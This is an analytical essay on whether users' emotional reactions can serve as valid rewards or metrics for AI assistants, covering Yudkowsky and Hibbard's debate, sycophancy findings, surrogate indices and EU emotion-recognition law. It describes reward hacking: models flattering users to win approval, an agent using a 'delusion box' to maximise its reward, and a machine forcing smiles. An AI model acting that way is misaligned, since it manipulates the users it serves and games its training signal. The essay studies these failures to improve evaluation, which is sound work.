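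In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky accepts that the machine could tell a smiling person from a molecular smiley-face, but argues that its reward could still count the smiley-face as a smile. He illustrates this with a story, possibly untrue, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but failed on new ones, because all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise clouds. Likewise, if the training photographs include human smiles but no molecular ones, "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit the examples equally well.

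Meta's chatbot is a small example of the same gap. Llama 3 could presumably have explained that a goodbye is an odd reply to a greeting, but training still led it to reply that way because goodbyes earned a higher reward.

Hibbard (2006) replied in a later email that people broadly agree on what counts as human, so a machine rewarded for matching that agreement would learn to classify things as people do. Hibbard had also dropped the plan to fix the detector in advance. In a 2004 version of the proposal, one process keeps learning to recognise happiness from people's agreement, while another learns how to act. Yudkowsky objected that the machine would then produce whatever its detector counted as people agreeing.

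Continued learning answers part of the objection, because people can correct a detector's mistakes once they see them. This works only while the machine can't control what people say. Yudkowsky's argument shows that examples can't guarantee the right category, but not how often a real detector will learn the wrong one, which depends on how the system learns.

### Real smiles with harmful causes

Yudkowsky separately describes a problem that even a perfect detector would not solve. Suppose a machine's reward counts only human smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it could force their faces into permanent smiles. Flattery is a much milder case. If an assistant praises the woman's café plan and she smiles, the smile is real and she may be happy, so a better detector would have no error to correct.

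Developers therefore need to know why a score is misleading. New reactions from users can correct a reward model that gives high scores to unwanted goodbyes, but they will confirm a high score for a harmful answer that users love. Meta's results may include both problems, since the repeated goodbyes were probably unwelcome but users do seem to have given hearts for the cheerful tone.

Yudkowsky suggested in 2003 that a machine rewarded for real smiles might satisfy its reward with a drug that causes euphoria. In an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind would look ahead, and would learn to associate happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with addiction. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but his understanding of the world never suggested drugging her or replacing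 her with a tape recording.

The example shows that a person can care about more than the signal they enjoy, but not that rewarding a machine for the signal would make it care in the same way. If larger models are more sycophantic because they understand users better, then better understanding can help a model score higher on the wrong reward. However, those models are far from the superintelligence Hibbard had in mind, and their developers did not reward them for predicted long-term happiness.

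Hibbard later described a related problem in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). If an agent scored each possible future by how the people living in it would rate their lives, it would have an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. Hibbard's solution is to score futures by the values people hold now.

Suppose the woman could keep her savings, or an AI could let her fall into debt and persuade her not to mind. She would rate the first future 7 out of 10 both now and later, and the second 2 now but 9 once persuaded. An AI that scored futures by her later values would therefore favour the debt, while one that used her present values would favour the savings. In Hibbard's design, a model of the present person explores a simulation of each future before rating it, so she would not be judging the café by her first reaction to the figures. The design also counts only people who exist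 at the start, which removes the incentive to create new people who are easy to please.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) moves further from the original proposal by rejecting rewards that depend only on what an agent observes. He draws on a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, in which an agent can put a "delusion box" between itself and the world and choose what it sees. An agent that receives its reward as an observation will use the box to give itself the maximum reward. Hibbard would instead define the goal in terms of the agent's best estimate of how the world really is. He compares this to caring about his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, not about what he can observe. An agent designed this way would treat a user's smile as one piece of evidence about the user's state, and producing smiles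 would not be its goal.

The proposal remains a mathematical framework, and Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, says that nobody could compute the 2012 agent in practice. He also agrees with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AI should not engineer people's preferences, but leaves open how people today would judge futures in which their values had changed. Some changes are improvements, and a system that kept following the physics students' first opinion of active classes, for example, might have kept giving them lectures.

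People's present values may also favour an assistant that pleases them. In the MIRI interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard warns that people will want the kind of close relationship with AI that makes it possible to manipulate them. He thinks they will resist the short-term benefits only if they understand the long-term consequences.

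## What can emotional signals validly be used for?

An emotional signal can be useful even if it makes a bad reward. When the woman with the café plan writes, "Wow. Thanks for nothing," the company has a good reason to read the conversation, even if it shouldn't train the assistant to give different advice. The table lists four uses, from least to most demanding.

| Use | What has to be true | Cost of a mistake |
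|---|---|---|
| Finding conversations to review | Failures are more common among flagged conversations than among others | A reviewer's time |
| Adapting the assistant's tone | The signal shows how the user feels now | An awkward reply |
| Comparing two versions of a model | The version that helps more gets better reactions on average | Releasing the worse version |
| Rewarding the model directly | The better answer gets the better reaction, even among new answers that training produces | A model that has learned the mistake |

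### Reviewing conversations and adapting tone

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations fail, and users complain in 20% of those and 4% of the others. Software that flags complaints will pick out 10 failures and 38 conversations that went fine. About 21% of the flagged conversations are failures, compared with 5% of a random sample, so reviewers will find about four times as many failures by reading flagged conversations as by reading the same number chosen at random. They can discard the flagged conversations that turn out to be fine.

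But this method misses the other 40 failures, including any that users enjoyed. Anthropic found evidence of such failures in a study where, among conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. So reviewers should also read a random sample of conversations, and some in which users were delighted with personal advice.

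Adapting tone requires a more accurate signal, because nobody checks the assistant's reading of the user's mood before it replies. But the signal only has to show what the user feels, not whether the answer helped. If the woman sounds upset, the assistant can acknowledge her disappointment and suggest a market stall. If it has misread her, she can correct it.

The danger is that the assistant will change its advice as well as its tone. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's assistant, was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. A sympathetic reply to the woman should include the same figures for rent and wages.

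### What averaging removes

A company can compare two versions of a model by randomly assigning users to one or the other and measuring each group's average emotional reaction. Random assignment makes the groups similar in temperament and in what they ask, and large groups reduce the effect of bad moods and detector errors. Habitual courtesy doesn't affect the comparison if it raises both versions' scores equally.

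Averaging doesn't remove an error that one version causes in many users. Suppose smile scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. Version B is less helpful than version A, which lowers its average score by 1 point, but it flatters users more, which raises its average by 3. With 100 users per version, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and B scores higher about 71% of the time. With 10,000 users per version, the standard error falls to 0.35 and B scores higher almost every time, so the extra data makes the company more confident in the wrong choice. The same thing happens if a friendlier version gets more polite thanks for equally good help.

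Repeated comparisons also start to work like training. A company that tests 50 small changes a year and keeps whichever version gets more smiles each time is selecting for smiles. It then needs the signal to stay accurate as the model changes, the same demanding requirement it would face if it used the signal directly as a reward.

### Checking whether the task succeeded

One remedy is to combine the emotional signal with a check that doesn't depend on the user's feelings, such as whether code passes its tests. But adding the two scores can still rank a failed answer above a correct one. If success is scored 0 or 1, the user's reaction is scored from −1 to +1, and each has a weight of 0.5, then a failed answer that charms the user (+1) gets 0.5, while a correct answer that annoys them (−1) gets 0.

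Developers can avoid this by multiplying:

reward = success × (1 + 0.1 × reaction).

An answer that fails the task check gets a reward of zero, while one that passes gets between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on the user's reaction. Reactions can therefore only affect the choice between answers that pass. This suits an assistant that books restaurants, such as LUSTER, where most of the benefit of the joint reward came from the task part.

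But the method works only as well as the check. A program can confirm that a formula returns the right total, but not that someone should sign a lease. Among answers that pass, flattering ones still score slightly higher.

### Asking users later

When developers can't check an answer automatically, they can ask a random sample of users some weeks later whether it helped. They can then use the replies to estimate how well each kind of initial emotional reaction predicts that an answer helped, for each kind of request.

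Suppose people who thanked the assistant for a spreadsheet formula later rate its help at 8 out of 10 on average, and people who complained rate it at 3. For business plans, those who thanked it give an average of 4, and those who complained give 6. A score calibrated to these ratings would put thanks 5 points above a complaint for formulas, but 2 points below for business plans. But people with sound plans may react differently from people with bad ones, whatever the assistant says, so developers also have to vary the answers at random to find out which ones cause better results.

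A survey can also correct averages. Suppose a formula based on last year's model predicts that users will give a new model an average rating of 7.4. If 2,000 randomly chosen users later give ratings that average 0.6 points below their predicted ones, the developers should lower the estimate to 6.8. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the corrected estimate would be accurate to within about 0.1. This correction removes the bias shared by the predictions, which recording more smiles could not do, but the developers have to repeat the survey whenever the model changes substantially.

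Anthropic's user ratings suggest that later opinions can differ sharply from first ones. When users appeared to have acted on advice that distorted their values or actions, the share of thumbs up fell below the baseline. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition." But Anthropic's software identified these cases partly from such expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to rate it well. Users who choose to give ratings may also differ from those who don't.

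The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them. They still rated the conversations favourably, and a later survey might not reveal the harm to them either. Nonresponse is another problem, since someone who lost their savings may have closed their account. Surveys also need to be large to detect small differences. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference between two models requires about 6,300 replies per model, or about 31,500 invitations if one user in five replies.

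### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Waiting months for each result would slow development, so companies often estimate long-term effects from short-term ones. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines a surrogate index as a prediction of a long-term outcome from one or more early measures and facts about the user. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many early measures into such an index.

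Developers start with older data that contain both the early measures, S, and the long-term outcome, Y. They use these to estimate

h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

the average outcome for people with early measures S and background characteristics X. They then randomly assign new users to two versions of the assistant and collect only the early measures. The difference in the average value of h between the two groups is the estimated long-term effect.

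*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for using early measures to estimate how different versions affect a later outcome. First, once we account for people's baseline characteristics, nothing else that affects the outcome may influence which version they get. Random assignment ensures this. Second, once we know people's baseline characteristics and early measures, knowing which version they got must tell us nothing more about the outcome. This is the surrogacy condition. Third, the same early measures must predict the same outcomes in the old data and the new experiment.

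Flattery can break both of the last two conditions. Suppose the old data give

predicted later rating = 4 + (1 if the user said thanks) + (2 if they said next day that they had what they needed).

A more flattering version raises the share of users who say thanks from 30% to 50%, and the share who think they have what they need from 60% to 65%. The index rises by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 points. But if flattery also leads more people to sign leases they can't afford, their later ratings might fall by 0.5. The index misses this effect because no early measure recorded the leases. Thanks and satisfaction also predict later ratings less well than before, because more of them now come from flattery.

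*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an index can fail even if the whole long-term effect passes through the early measures. People whose lives are going well may both thank an assistant more and do better later. An index based on the old data would then overstate the long-term benefit of a change that earns more thanks. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change increases short-term engagement but reduces the number of people who stay.

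The surrogate index has worked well for some business outcomes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test groups. Conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with those based on day 63 about 95% of the time. The index identified 65% to 79% of the changes that had a clear benefit at day 63. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index matched the measured effect on 18 months of revenue after one month. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

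Netflix had an important advantage over anyone who wants to predict welfare, because its index used early values of the measure it was trying to predict. *Evaluating for the long term* calls this an "autosurrogate". An assistant's developers have no early measure of whether a café will survive. If they chose to predict continued use because it is easy to record, their index would predict engagement instead of welfare.

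### Keeping a signal out of training

Developers can also leave a signal out of the reward and use it as a check. They might train on task success and use frustration in users' messages only to monitor each new model. If task success and frustration both rise, they should find out why. Training has not directly rewarded the model for keeping frustration out of users' messages, so the signal is more likely to mean what it meant before training.

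The check stays independent only if developers also avoid using it to choose between versions. OpenAI had no such independent check when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Training on a related signal can cause the same problem. For example, training on thumbs up will probably increase smiles too, so smiles would not be an independent test of the result.

Keeping a signal out of training does not fix the faults it already had, since users enjoyed flattery before anyone trained a model on their reactions. A survey some weeks later would be a better check, but developers may also want to use it for calibration. They could use half the replies for each purpose, so that the model would not benefit from chance patterns in one half. But any bias in how people answer the survey would affect both halves, so developers would still need another kind of check, such as a measured outcome.

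### A study that would test validity

A direct test would trace each step from the answer to the user's welfare. For each request, the assistant would write two acceptable answers that differed, for example, in how prominently they gave a warning, and researchers would show the user one at random. They would record the user's face, voice and next message. They would also immediately ask how the user felt, but only for half of the participants, because the question might affect what people express.

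Some weeks later, when people had had time to act on the answer, the researchers would ask everyone whether it had helped. They would also measure an outcome that didn't depend on opinion, such as a test score, a debt or whether a program still ran. They could then see whether the answers that drew warmer reactions also led to better results for the same kind of request. If not, the intermediate measurements would show where the link broke, for example between what people expressed and what they felt, or between what they felt and how they later judged the answer.

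The researchers would then train the assistant on the recorded expressions of emotion and repeat the whole experiment with its new answers, because training can change what those expressions show about whether the assistant helped.

A study would need about 1,570 people for each kind of answer to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on the outcome. Testing ten kinds of request separately would take about 31,000 people in total. Researchers also couldn't ethically give someone a flattering answer that might cost them $60,000, so they would have to study the largest harms in other ways, such as following people who have already received such advice.

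Researchers have already carried out most of these steps separately.

| Part of the study | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing expressions with felt emotion | Cowen and colleagues | Answers to people's requests |
| Assigning responses at random and asking for opinions at once | Cheng and colleagues | Recorded expressions and later outcomes |
| Comparing opinions with an objective result | Deslauriers and colleagues | Recorded expressions and a longer delay |
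| Measuring wellbeing a month later | Kirk and colleagues | Recorded expressions and the effects of single answers |
| Training on reactions and testing the new model | Han and colleagues | Evidence that users were better off |

Methods for learning users' considered judgement of a particular answer some weeks later are the least developed. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance.

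### What developers aim for and what they measure

Developers now say they don't want to maximise momentary reactions. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. After the sycophantic update, it changed how it uses feedback and began improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return to things out of habit, as the social media experiments found.

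OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is a statement of intent, and OpenAI must still decide which time is beneficial. In an account of how it protects users' wellbeing, Anthropic says that it trains Claude on sensitive topics using both human preferences and data based on its own ideas about Claude's character. People's reactions therefore still contribute to the reward, although these reactions are deliberate judgements about how Claude should act.

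Most of the measurements that companies publish describe their models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI's October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, includes that test and others that use simulated users and cases flagged by real users.

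Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Using software, it also found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which users made ordinary requests for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. When tested on relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

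One of Anthropic's tests shows why pleasing users can conflict with these aims. The company had newer models continue old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. A reward based on users' immediate reactions might well have favoured Opus's behaviour.

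Independent researchers have also begun to test models for their effects on people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did especially badly at supporting users' own learning. The scores came from another language model and matched those of most of the human experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed.

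None of these scores measures what later happened to a user. The main research by developers that did measure this is OpenAI's work with MIT, but Phang and colleagues studied the effects of a month's use, and developers can't use those results to reward individual answers.

### Consent and European law

Unlike pressing a thumbs-up button, frowning at a screen isn't a choice to give feedback, and the user may not know that a camera has recorded it. Consent to use a camera or microphone for a conversation is therefore not the same as consent to train an AI on the emotions it picks up. Calibrating these emotional signals would be even more intrusive, because a company would have to connect people's reactions with what later happened to their health, money or relationships.

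European Union rules on emotion recognition depend on where people are and what kind of data the software uses. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the law mentions how much emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and within one person.

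The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, but concluding that they are happy would be emotion recognition. A workplace assistant whose developers treated employees' smiles as evidence of pleasure would therefore probably violate the ban.

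Written words are not biometric data, so under the guidelines the ban does not cover analysis of the emotion in a text. *Teaching without emotions* reaches the same conclusion for education. A company could therefore analyse its employees' messages to a coding assistant, as Nam and colleagues did, without breaking the ban, although data protection law would still apply. But HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers inferring emotions from keystrokes, meaning the way an employee types.

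Companies may use emotion recognition outside workplaces and education, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says the Act classifies it as high-risk. This classification brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

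The amendments did not postpone the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026. These rules require organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. Informing people may change the expressions being measured, as it did with the museum visitors who exaggerated theirs.
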